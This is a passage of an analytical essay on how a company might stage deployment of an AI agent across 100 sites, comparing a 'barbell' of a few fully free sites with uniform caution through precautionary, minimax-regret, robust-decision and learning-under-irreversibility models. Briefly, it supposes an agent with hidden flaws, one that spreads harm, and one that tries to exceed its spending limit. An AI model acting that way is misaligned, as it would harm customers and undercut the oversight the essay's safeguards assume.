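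Much of the barbell's advantage depends on all sites sharing the same threshold. If each site had its own independent threshold, the cautious policy would still lose five sites on average, but its chance of losing more than ten would be only about 1%, and its chance of losing all 100 would be effectively zero. The barbell would lose five for certain and have a chance q of losing everything, so spreading would be safer for almost any realistic q.

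Taleb is the barbell's best-known advocate, but he and his co-authors recommend spreading exposure in such cases. They favour the 1/n rule, which divides an investment or a risk equally among n sources so that no single error can cause total failure. They would rather humanity released small amounts of many pollutants than a large amount of one that looks safe at low doses. They add that the rule works best when the sources are uncorrelated, and that total exposure has to fall when they are not. If 100 offices use the same AI model, many faults can come from that single source. A company that used several unrelated models would come closer to having uncorrelated sources.

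The offices run the same model but have different customers and records, so the truth may lie between one shared threshold and 100 separate ones. If there is a 20% chance that the threshold is shared and an 80% chance that the thresholds are independent, the cautious policy's chance of total loss falls from 5% to 1%. The barbell then needs a q below 1%.

The agent might also have no failure mode. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the cautious policy has a 0.5% chance of losing 100 sites. The barbell has a 10% chance of a failure at its five sites and a 10% × q chance that the failure spreads to the rest. Both chances of total loss are a tenth of what they were before, so the break-even rate for q is still 5% if the threshold is shared. A company can therefore compare the two policies' chances of total loss without knowing how likely a flaw is, but it needs some idea of that likelihood to decide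 whether either policy is better than keeping every site locked.

### Ruin and systemic harm

An expected loss of 5 + 95q gives the last site lost the same weight as the first. Taleb and colleagues think this kind of calculation fails when the loss is ruin, such as the extinction of a species. They measure harm by how much it destroys and for how long. By that measure, permanent destruction is infinitely bad, as is any chance of it, so no finite benefit can justify the risk.

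They apply this reasoning only to harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed. Systemic harm spreads through a whole system, while local harm stays where it began. Harm is fat-tailed when the largest event can dominate the total. Wealth has fat tails, because one person can own more than billions of others combined, while weight has thin tails, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. They invoke the precautionary principle for systemic, fat-tailed harm, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action, and accept ordinary risk management for other harm.

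"The Precautionary Principle", a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, distinguishes local harm from systemic harm, and so treats nuclear power and genetically modified crops differently. A reactor accident can be terrible, but experts have studied the risks closely, and the harm from a small number of reactors should stay local. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. The paper therefore considers even small amounts of such crops a systemic risk.

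The number of free sites in a barbell matters less than whether a failure at one can spread beyond it. Taleb and colleagues encourage barriers that let people experiment while keeping any harm local, and they write that "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." Five free sites behind a reliable barrier would fit this advice, but even one would be too many if its failure could cause irreversible harm across society. Bankruptcy would ruin the company, but their paper is about ruin for society as a whole and leaves most risks to a single person's fortune to individual preference.

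The biologist Trevor Charles questioned whether anyone can separate global risks from local ones in practice, and asked for an example of how scientific analysis does it. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (Taleb et al., 2014) answers that analysts can study the connections along which harm might travel. Panic can spread between markets, overloads between power stations and infections between people, and in each case a boundary has to confine the damage.

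This answer helps identify possible routes for harm but gives little indication of how likely harm is to take them. The University of Georgia's Parrott Lab similarly complained that the original paper leaves out biological constraints on how its imagined crop disaster could unfold. Almost any AI agent with internet access is connected to systems around the world. If a connection alone made a risk systemic, hardly any free trial would be allowed, so a company also has to judge how well each barrier holds.

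The neurologist Steven Novella objected that the mathematics was too absolute. In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), he agreed that society should tolerate essentially no risk to civilisation, but said he would accept a trillion-to-one chance of destroying the Earth in exchange for cheap, clean fusion power. He also pointed out that banning one technology means relying more on others, which carry their own risks.

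Taleb and his co-authors replied to their critics as a group in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*. They dismissed the claim that progress requires taking risks, arguing that most new technologies fail, and said that a valid rebuttal must show that a field has thin tails or no systemic effects. That standard is reasonable for exempting a technology from the principle, but it doesn't answer Novella's point about alternatives. If every available option carries some chance of ruin, every option is infinitely bad under the principle, so it can't rank them.

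Bartha and DesRoches avoid the infinities in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021). Their rule picks the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. If losing all 100 sites counts as the catastrophe, the rule selects the barbell when q is 4.9% and the cautious policy when q is 5.1%, however large the difference in benefits. Such a small change in q seems too minor to decide the policy, especially when the company can only guess at q.

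A less absolute approach is to demand a margin of safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. For the company with 100 sites, this could mean choosing the barbell only if even pessimistic estimates of q are well below 5%.

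### Many trials and many developers

A chance of ruin that looks acceptable in one trial may be unacceptable over many. If each trial has an independent chance r of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in n trials is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 trials, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody can keep taking even tiny risks of ruin indefinitely, because each one seems as reasonable as the last.

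The total grows this way only if the risk per trial stays roughly constant. If each trial were half as risky as the one before, starting from 0.1%, the combined risk would never exceed 0.2%. The trials also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a particular model has a fatal flaw, which would appear in the first trial. Repeating the trial 1,000 times with the same model would leave the total risk at 0.1%. A shared flaw can therefore make repeated trials of one model less dangerous than the formula implies, although it makes releasing that model at many sites at once more dangerous.

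Trials by different developers may fit the formula better, because their models and safeguards are less alike. If ten developers each ran 100 independent trials with a 0.1% chance of ruin per trial, each would see a risk of about 10% from its own work, but together they would create the same 63% risk as one developer running 1,000 trials. The same calculation applies to containment failures that harm people outside the company. If ten companies each had a barbell with a q of 1%, and all their free sites failed, the chance of at least one containment failure would be nearly 10%.

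Virus research offers a worked example. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, use a rate of two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in well-regulated American laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for a decade would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They also cite an estimate that an infected worker would have at least a 10% chance of starting an extensive outbreak. Together, these figures imply that the ten laboratories would have around a 2% chance of causing such an outbreak over the decade, even though each has only a 0.2% chance of an infection in a given year.

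National figures can leave out much of the total in the same way. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) starts with an estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles the estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The resulting worldwide estimate is 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

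A single developer has limited control over the combined risk. If one of the ten AI developers cancelled all its trials, the total risk from the other nine would still be about 59%.

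## Choosing how much to deploy without probabilities

The comparisons so far assume an average permission of 0.05. A company also has to decide how much freedom to give its agent in total, often without any probabilities. Decision theorists have several rules for such choices. Following one of them, minimax regret, often means giving an innovation to part of a population and withholding it from the rest, which resembles a barbell.

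### Three rules on one table

Suppose that when the company gives a site full permission, it gains 1 unit if the agent is sound and loses 19 units if the agent has a hidden flaw. If it locks the site, it gains and loses nothing. The last column shows each option's largest regret, or shortfall from the best choice.

| Sites with full permission | Agent is sound | Agent has a hidden flaw | Largest regret |
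|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | +5 | −95 | 95 |
| 100 | +100 | −1,900 | 1,900 |

To maximise expected value, the company has to guess the chance of a flaw. If it guesses 2%, freeing all 100 sites is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,900 = 60 units, more than either alternative. If it guesses 10%, freeing them all is worth −100 units, and the company should lock every site. Freeing every site is the best choice for any guess below 5%, and locking every site is best for any guess above it.

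This assumes that every unit matters equally. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) notes that expected value can also favour a mix if large losses matter disproportionately. Suppose the company has reserves of 2,000 units and maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, so that each unit lost matters more than the one before. If it guesses a 2% chance of a flaw, it should free about 63 sites, though that number still depends on the guess.

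Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, which here means locking every site. Locking every site would still be the choice even if a sound agent gained a million units per site, because only the worst case counts. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate economics, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

A company using maximin could run a hundred successful trials and still never approve a site for deployment. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a broad class of problems, a planner can satisfy maximin by keeping the status quo and ignoring the data. Because data are noisy, anyone who adopts innovations after good results will sometimes adopt a harmful one, and the benefits of the good ones don't count under maximin.

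The minimax regret choice is to free five sites. Locking every site has a regret of 100 if the agent is sound, and freeing every site has a regret of 1,900 if it is flawed. Freeing five sites has a regret of 95 in either case.

### Manski's case for splitting a population

The economist Charles Manski has developed the fullest argument for this kind of split. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he illustrates it with an imaginary disease, x-pox. Everyone in a community catches it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. Researchers know that exactly one of two treatments works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

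If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community lives or the whole community dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Only the community can hedge this way, since an individual can't. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy. The argument for splitting is much stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because the agency learns from the first wave which treatment works and can save everyone in the second.

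The x-pox treatments are equally uncertain, but more often a planner knows how well the status quo works and has to decide how widely to use an innovation. Let W be the status quo's value per person, and let L and U be the innovation's worst and best possible values per person, with W between them. Suppose the planner gives the innovation to a share δ of the population.

If the innovation turns out as good as possible, the planner regrets withholding it from everyone else, and the regret is (1 − δ)(U − W). If it turns out as bad as possible, the planner regrets using it at all, and the regret is δ(W − L). Raising δ reduces the regret from withholding a good innovation and increases the regret from using a bad one. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

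(1 − δ)(U − W) = δ(W − L), which gives δ = (U − W) / (U − L).

In the table, W is 0, U is 1 and L is −19, so the share is 1/20, or 5%. If L were −999, the share would be 0.1%. As L falls without limit, the share goes to zero, so a planner who cannot put a lower bound on the innovation's value should not use it.

Lowering the barbell's cap on losses therefore lets the company deploy more. If it could limit the worst loss of any kind at a free site to 9 units instead of 19, the share would double to 10%.

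A small share also reduces regret only slightly. The five free sites reduce the largest regret from 100 to 95, and in general a share of δ reduces it by a fraction δ compared with using no innovation. With L at −999, the ideal share is a tenth of one site. Freeing a whole site would risk a regret of 999 to reduce the regret of missing out from 100 to 99, so the company should lock them all. When the possible losses are large, minimax regret alone gives a company little reason to prefer a barbell to a total ban. A stronger reason would have to come from what the company learns from the free sites.

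### Two extremes or a middling dose

Manski's formula divides people between two extremes. If the share is 5%, one person in 20 receives the full innovation and the other 19 receive none. But the formula doesn't show that this is better than giving everyone a twentieth of a dose, because the planner in Manski's model can give each person only one of two treatments.

Suppose the company can also choose moderate caution. If gains and losses are both proportional to permission, 100 sites at 0.05 permission gain 5 units when the agent is sound and lose 95 when it is flawed. Five free sites give the same results, so minimax regret ranks the barbell and uniform caution equally.

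If a flaw instead does 19 × a² in damage at each site, where a is the site's permission level, uniform caution does better than the barbell. The company could raise every site to about 0.2 and reduce its largest regret to about 80. The barbell does better if a flaw does its full damage at any permission level above zero. Minimax regret helps the company decide how much to deploy, but whether to concentrate or spread that deployment still depends on how harm grows with permission.

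Manski's own work on drug doses shows that the rule doesn't inherently favor extremes. Trials often compare a high dose with no drug and test nothing in between. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (Manski 2023) considers the choice between a zero, medium and high dose of a drug. In its example, patients' average welfare is 0.44 with no drug and 0.65 with the high dose, on a scale where 1 means neither disease nor side effects. Nobody has tested the medium dose, but average welfare with it must lie between 0.27 and 0.81, because both benefits and side effects grow with the dose.

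Under minimax regret, 31% of patients get the untested medium dose and 69% get the high dose. If the high dose is expensive enough, 69% get the medium dose and 31% get no drug. In both cases, the rule mixes the poorly understood option with the better of the two well-understood ones. This mixture looks like a barbell when the poorly understood option is at one end of the scale, as full permission for an AI agent usually is. If companies also know little about intermediate permission, the mixture depends on the bounds for each level.

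### Changing the share as evidence arrives

Manski's adaptive rule recalculates the share for each new group of people, using whatever bounds the evidence then supports. His main example is a school district considering a summer programme to prepare students for high school. Without the programme, students complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades. At first, the district knows only that the average with it is between 0 and 4, so it enrols (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5% of students.

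After a year, the district sees that 90% of the enrolled students have completed the first grade. Their average over four years must therefore be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40%. Results from later grades narrow the range further.

| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
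| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The share can also fall as evidence comes in. In Manski's example of a new treatment for a deadly disease, 10% of patients on the new treatment die in the first year, compared with 20% on the old one. The share receiving the new treatment still falls from 30% to 28%, because those deaths rule out the best outcomes that had seemed possible. It later rises to 98% and then 100%. In another example, the share receiving a costly treatment for a chronic disease climbs to 74% in the twelfth year, then drops to zero in the eighteenth, when it is clear that the benefits do not justify the cost.

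Manski likes the adaptive rule partly because it treats each group as well as current knowledge allows, without sacrificing one group for the benefit of the next. But it may not minimise the largest regret over all the groups together. A planner who cared about later groups might give the innovation to more people early on to learn faster, or might give it to fewer.

The rule is harder to apply to AI because time without incident does not necessarily narrow the bounds. Each year of school results removes part of the range automatically, since a student who has completed a grade cannot lose it. A month without incident at a free site does not rule out a fault that rare circumstances would trigger. Unless the company has another reason to raise L, the formula gives the same 5% after a quiet year as on the first day. Tighter caps or an inspection that rules out a particular fault could raise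 L.

### Who decides what is possible

The formula needs no probabilities, but someone still has to choose L and U. With U at 1, an adviser who thinks a free site could lose 19 units would recommend a share 50 times as large as an adviser who thinks it could lose 999. With L at −19, raising U from 1 to 10 increases the share from 5% to 34%, so a supplier has an obvious reason to exaggerate the agent's potential. For new medicines, Manski proposes that an expert board set the bounds and that the regulator publish the rule it applies to them. This would make the judgement easier to inspect, but the experts could still disagree.

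The bounds also assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where this assumption fails. A government could apply different emissions rules to different firms, but each rule would affect everyone because they share the same climate.

The same problem arises if a fault can spread between sites. If a failure at any free site could make all 100 sites lose 19 units each, freeing even one would risk a regret of 1,900. Under minimax regret, the company would then lock every site as long as it considered such a spread possible, however unlikely.

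In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) think this division between possible and impossible is too rigid. They let the decision maker give each state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, then multiply the regret in that state by its degree of membership. Suppose the company gives full membership to the sound agent and the contained flaw, but 4% to a flaw that spreads. The weighted regret from the spreading flaw is then 4% × 1,900 = 76, which is below 95, so freeing five sites is again the best choice. With 10% membership, the weighted regret would be 190, and the company should lock every site.

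Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to one, so the company can change one degree without adjusting the others. In this example, though, they are used in much the same way as probabilities. A company that cannot say how likely a spreading flaw is may find it just as hard to say how fully the flaw belongs among the possibilities.

Dominitz and Manski also add a residual state for surprises that nobody can describe in advance. Since nobody knows what each option would be worth in that state, they suggest setting bounds on how much better or worse one option could be than another. Their version of the precautionary principle compares a safe option with one that is open to unpleasant surprises. Minimax regret favors the safe option if the weighted regret from a surprise exceeds the weighted regret from playing safe in the states that people can describe. They acknowledge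 that choosing the weight for the residual state may be hard.

Minimax regret may also fail to give a single answer. Manski's formula is the only solution when the planner knows the bounds exactly. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret when the planner has only noisy data and the range of possible effects is wide. Two of these rules can give different shares for the same results.

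In one of their examples, a government is deciding whether to adopt a policy after seeing its estimated effects in other countries. The government assumes a limit on how far the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country. If that limit is more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, several decision rules tie for best under minimax regret. If it is less, only one rule is best, and it adopts the policy for everyone or for no one. So minimax regret doesn't always favour splitting a population, even when the better choice is uncertain.

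### Treating equals unequally

A company with five free sites treats similar customers differently, and the agent may harm some of them while others never encounter it. Manski takes seriously the objection that this violates the principle of equal treatment of equals. He replies by distinguishing equality before a decision from equality after it. If the x-pox agency assigns treatments by lottery, everyone has the same chance of survival beforehand, although half of them die.

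Manski notes that Americans have already accepted some policies of this kind, such as random tax audits, random calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. Medical ethics also permits doctors to randomise patients when nobody knows which treatment is better. But he concedes that democracies ordinarily expect equal treatment after the fact, and that governments did not introduce those lotteries to cope with uncertainty about which policy works. A society might reasonably insist on treating everyone alike and give up the benefits of diversification. Manski's *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025) returns to this possible preference for equal treatment.

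His reply is weaker for a company that chooses its free sites without a lottery. The company might pick five offices because their customers have small accounts and any losses would be cheap to repair. Those customers would not have had an equal chance of avoiding the trial, and they might be poorer than average. Choosing the easiest sites also makes the results less informative about the other 95 offices. A lottery among sites that meet the same safety conditions would reduce both problems, and asking customers for consent would help with the fairness objection.

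### Robust Decision Making and adaptive pathways

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes Robust Decision Making (RDM) as a set of methods for making better decisions without better predictions. Analysts start with several policies and simulate each one many times under different assumptions. They then look for the combinations of assumptions that make a policy fail, revise the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The resulting policy may not be the best in any single future.

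Here is a small version for the company with 100 sites. In the fifth future, harm is proportional to permission, but an agent with full permission can spread that harm.

| Possible future | Five free sites | 100 sites at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is sound | +5 | +5 |
| A flaw does harm in proportion to permission | −95 | −95 |
| A flaw does harm in proportion to the square of permission | −95 | −5 |
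| A flaw does full harm at any permission above zero | −95 | −1,900 |
| A flaw spreads from the fully free sites to all 100 | −1,900 | −95 |

If the company can survive a loss of 100 units, each policy fails in one future. The barbell fails if the flaw spreads, and uniform caution fails if very low permission is enough to cause full harm. Counting the futures doesn't settle which policy is better, because someone chose which ones to include. But knowing how each policy fails helps the company decide what to investigate. Better barriers between sites would make the barbell safer, and testing whether serious faults occur at very low permission would show how dangerous uniform caution is.

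*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares ways of deciding how much pollution a community should release into a simulated lake. Beyond an unknown threshold, excess nutrients could damage the lake irreversibly. Lempert and Collins tested maximising expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision making. The three robust versions identified similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. A company that considers only "lock everything" and "free everything" would therefore get little from robust decision making.

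Such analyses sometimes favour mixed policies, but the mixtures are often unlike a barbell. In an early application of RDM, its developers compared four options across 1,611 simulated futures: a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, both, and neither. Using both proved robust, including when judged by minimax regret. But that combination applied to the whole economy, whereas a barbell treats different parts of a population very differently.

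Other analyses favour more caution overall. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies a robust method to the disagreements between models of the climate and the economy, and its results support cutting emissions faster. The policy that a robust analysis supports depends on which harms and options are included.

Adaptive pathways mix policies over time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) sets out the approach, in which planners commit to short-term actions and prepare a framework for later ones. For each action, they work out what conditions would make it stop meeting their goals and which actions could replace it. They also choose a warning sign that would leave enough time to switch. Disasters usually make poor warning signs because they are rare and come too late.

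The company could use this approach with either a barbell or uniform caution. It might decide before the trial that a free site would return to a permission of 0 if the agent tried to exceed its spending limit three times in one month. Someone would need the authority and staff to lock the site that day, since a warning is useful only if the company can still act on it.

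## Learning from deployment that may be irreversible

If the company cannot undo a failure at a free site, it has a reason to wait until it knows more about the agent. But it may learn little about the agent without using it. Economists have modelled both problems, and the best policy in their models ranges from no deployment to full deployment, depending mostly on how the economists assume people learn about the harm.

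### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop natural land. Claude Henry studied the same kind of choice in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Both papers found that people who expect to know more later should be more reluctant to make an irreversible choice now, even if they are indifferent to risk. Waiting lets them act on what they learn, a benefit economists call option value.

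Suppose the agent, working freely at all 100 sites, would earn the company $1 million a year, but there is a 30% chance it has a flaw that would also do $3 million of damage a year. The company plans for two years and values a dollar in the second year at 90 cents in the first. On average, full deployment is worth $1 million − 30% × $3 million = $100,000 a year.

If the company can never withdraw the agent, deploying everywhere now is worth $100,000 + 0.9 × $100,000 = $190,000. Waiting a year and then deploying, with no new information, is worth only 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000. But if the company will find out during the first year whether the agent is flawed, it can wait and deploy only if the agent is sound, which is worth 0.9 × 70% × $1 million = $630,000. The option value is $630,000 − $90,000 = $540,000. A company that ignored the coming information would deploy at once and give up $630,000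 − $190,000 = $440,000.

This result depends on deployment being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a flawed agent after the first year, it should deploy immediately, because it would earn the first year's $100,000 and still have the $630,000.

A pilot is a compromise between deploying and waiting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, deployment is irreversible because the firm cannot recover what it spent on implementation, and the main uncertainty is how capable future AI will be. Waiting keeps the firm's options open but teaches it nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot teaches the firm this at limited cost, but it is valuable only if what the firm learns would improve a later deployment.

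### When only deployment reveals the harm

In the example, the company learned about the flaw without using the agent. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is unrealistic for many harms from AI. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he finds that if people learn about harm only by adopting AI, there is generally a case for adopting it faster, especially if they can reverse the adoption.

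In the model in Gans's January 2024 draft, a planner chooses what share x of possible adoption to allow in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in that period is also x. The planner is a government, but the arithmetic is the same for a company that bears all the damage its agent does.

Let b be the yearly benefit of full adoption, d the yearly damage if the AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and β the value of second-year money relative to first-year money. For the company, b = $1 million, d = $3 million, μ = 0.3 and β = 0.9. A first year without visible harm lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the AI is harmful. If it has deployed at half its sites, for example, the estimate falls from 30% to about 18%.

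If adoption is reversible, the company withdraws the agent when harm appears and otherwise expands to every site. The two years together are worth

x(b − μd) + β[b − μd + μx(d − b)].

Here, both parts increase with x because early adoption brings in a small expected profit and makes the company more likely to find the flaw in time. The company should therefore deploy everywhere at once and expect to earn $730,000.

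Full adoption (x = 1) can be worthwhile even if the company expects to lose money in the first year. Its expected total payoff is positive whenever the chance of harm, μ, is below (1 + β)b / (d + βb), which is about 49% here. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cutoff to about 90%. That sign must be wrong, because under the draft's own payoffs, full adoption loses an average of $440,000 when the chance of harm is 60%.

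If adoption is irreversible, any sites where the company has deployed a flawed agent keep losing money in the second year. Subtracting that loss gives

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term contains x(1 − x) because deploying at more sites makes the company more likely to discover the flaw but leaves fewer sites for the discovery to protect. The total is highest at

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2βμ(d − b)],

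which is about 59% for the company. Deploying at 59 sites is worth about $280,000, compared with $190,000 for deploying everywhere and $90,000 for waiting. The draft's printed formula gives 77% instead, but the payoffs show that this would earn about $17,000 less.

The best first deployment depends on how likely the flaw is. If the chance is below about 21%, the company should deploy everywhere, even though it can't withdraw. As the chance rises from there to about 37%, the best share of sites falls from 100% to about 41%. Above that, the best share is zero. At a 40% chance, even the best partial deployment would lose money on average, so the draft's cutoff of about 42% is too high. With these benefits and damages, starting with only five sites is never the best choice.

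Gans's advice to policymakers is closer to the barbell than his model is. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he argues for making AI adoption more reversible and for running more small-scale experiments that could identify harms while people can still limit the damage. The case for reversibility follows from his model. The case for small experiments needs a different assumption, because in the model a deployment at five sites would have only a 5% chance of revealing that a system is harmful.

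The model is also a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose the damage is $100 million a year and the chance of a flaw is 1%. The expected yearly profit is then zero, and under the formula the best policy is irreversible deployment at half the sites. This is because Gans's planner cares only about average results and can learn quickly only by deploying widely. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million should not follow this policy.

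Reducing the damage in advance can matter more than adjusting the size of the first deployment. If better repairs lowered the damage in the original example from $3 million to $2 million a year, the company should deploy everywhere at once, even if it could not reverse the decision. Gans points out that such measures can partly replace learning. They make deployment cheaper but also reduce the value of discovering the flaw.

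Withdrawal also requires something to switch to. Gans worries that by the time a harm appears, developers may have concentrated on so few AI designs that no safer alternative is ready. He therefore recommends funding research on designs the market neglects. The equivalent for the company might be keeping staff who can do the work themselves or maintaining a system from another supplier.

### When time alone reveals the harm

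The case for early adoption disappears if researchers can find the harm without it, which Gans calls "lab learning". Suppose a laboratory has a fixed chance of finding the flaw within a year, however many sites use the agent. If deployment is irreversible, the company should wait whenever that chance is above about 19%, because live sites would add nothing to what it learns. If deployment is reversible, the company should deploy everywhere, since the expected profit is positive and it can withdraw the agent after bad news.

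Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a larger model in which people learn over time. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which every sector still using it suffers damage and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming.

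Let Q_N and Q_O be a sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and let D be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector where D is at least 1 should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The terms in brackets are the long-run cost of being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

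Solving for D gives a threshold, L:

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − Q_O/Q_N) / (μλη) − (Q_O/Q_N) / (ρ − g_O)].

Sectors with potential damage below a threshold L adopt the new technology fully, and the rest don't use it at all. The threshold rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as fear of a disaster declines, so adoption spreads from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous.

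Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the new technology grows by either 2.6% or 3.8%, and the discount rate is 4%. With these values, the threshold formula implies the following adoption paths.

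| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly because the early gains are small and the fear of disaster is high. It then speeds up because L depends on 1/μ. A fall in μ from 4% to 3% therefore raises the threshold more than a fall from 14% to 13% does.

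A faster-growing technology eventually spreads more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its capability and a delay sacrifices little compared with its very large future benefits. This result depends on damage increasing in proportion to capability. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

In year 30, the economy in the middle column resembles a barbell, with 29% of sectors using the technology freely and 71% not using it. But society chooses the free sectors because it already believes they are the least dangerous, as it would under risk tiers. These sectors also don't serve as trials, because society learns nothing from adoption in this model. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn and could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave this to future work.

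The better assumption for AI probably depends on the kind of harm. Gans argues that a laboratory can miss effects that appear only after many people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but affect behaviour broadly once everyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment this way, by retraining a model and testing it. A company can test how its agent handles a forged invoice without a live site, but it may have to run the agent at a live site to learn whether staff gradually stop checking its work.

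### Caps on firms that don't bear all the harm

A company that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes has too little reason to be careful. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such companies adopt a new technology too early. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A government could correct this by taxing the technology differently in each sector, or by banning it in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. For either policy, the government would need to know something about the damage in each sector.

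*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines what a regulator can do without knowing what a developer will learn about its own technology. The developer can scale up its work but cannot reverse the increase, and at any given level of confidence it wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result over every way the developer might learn.

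One such policy is a fixed fee with a hard quota. The developer pays once to take part and can then expand up to the quota at no extra charge, but it can't exceed the quota, however confident it becomes.

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. For each unit of scale, the developer gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 2 if it is harmful. The rest of society gains or loses the same amounts, but if the technology is harmful, it also loses 0.2 times the square of the scale. The developer expects to gain 0.4 per unit, so it would keep expanding if nobody stopped it. At a scale of 100, the rest of society would expect to lose 360.

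In this example, the quota is 10, the scale that maximises the developer's and society's combined expected payoff. The fee is 4, the developer's whole expected gain at that scale. If the developer learns nothing, it expands to 10. Society then breaks even on the technology and keeps the fee, so its payoff is 4. If the developer discovers the truth right after paying, it stops at once when the technology is harmful, and society's expected payoff rises to 12.

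The proof shows that the fee and quota guarantee society an expected payoff of at least 4, whatever the developer learns. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing. In that case it will not pay more than its expected gain, so society can get at most the combined payoff at the best scale, which is 4.

The last step is to show that learning never makes society worse off under the policy. If bad news leads the developer to stop early, the regulator would have wanted to stop at least as early, so society does better than it would have at the quota. If the news is good enough to continue, the developer still stops at the quota. Its beliefs there may be higher or lower than the original 80%, but they must average out to 80%.

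Without a quota, the worst case is a developer that becomes slightly more optimistic each time nothing goes wrong, and so stays just confident enough to continue long after the regulator would have stopped. A harmful technology may be unlikely to reach a large scale this way, but the harm can grow faster with scale than the probability falls, so society's expected loss has no limit. A constant tax per unit of scale doesn't prevent this, because a developer that is optimistic enough will pay it. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, and a quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

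Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a quota the regulator adjusts as it learns is still the best policy in the worst case. But the changes should depend only on the regulator's own evidence, not on how confident the developer says it is. A company could apply the same principle to its free sites by having someone other than the trial's manager decide whether to add more.

### Speed limits and the value of time

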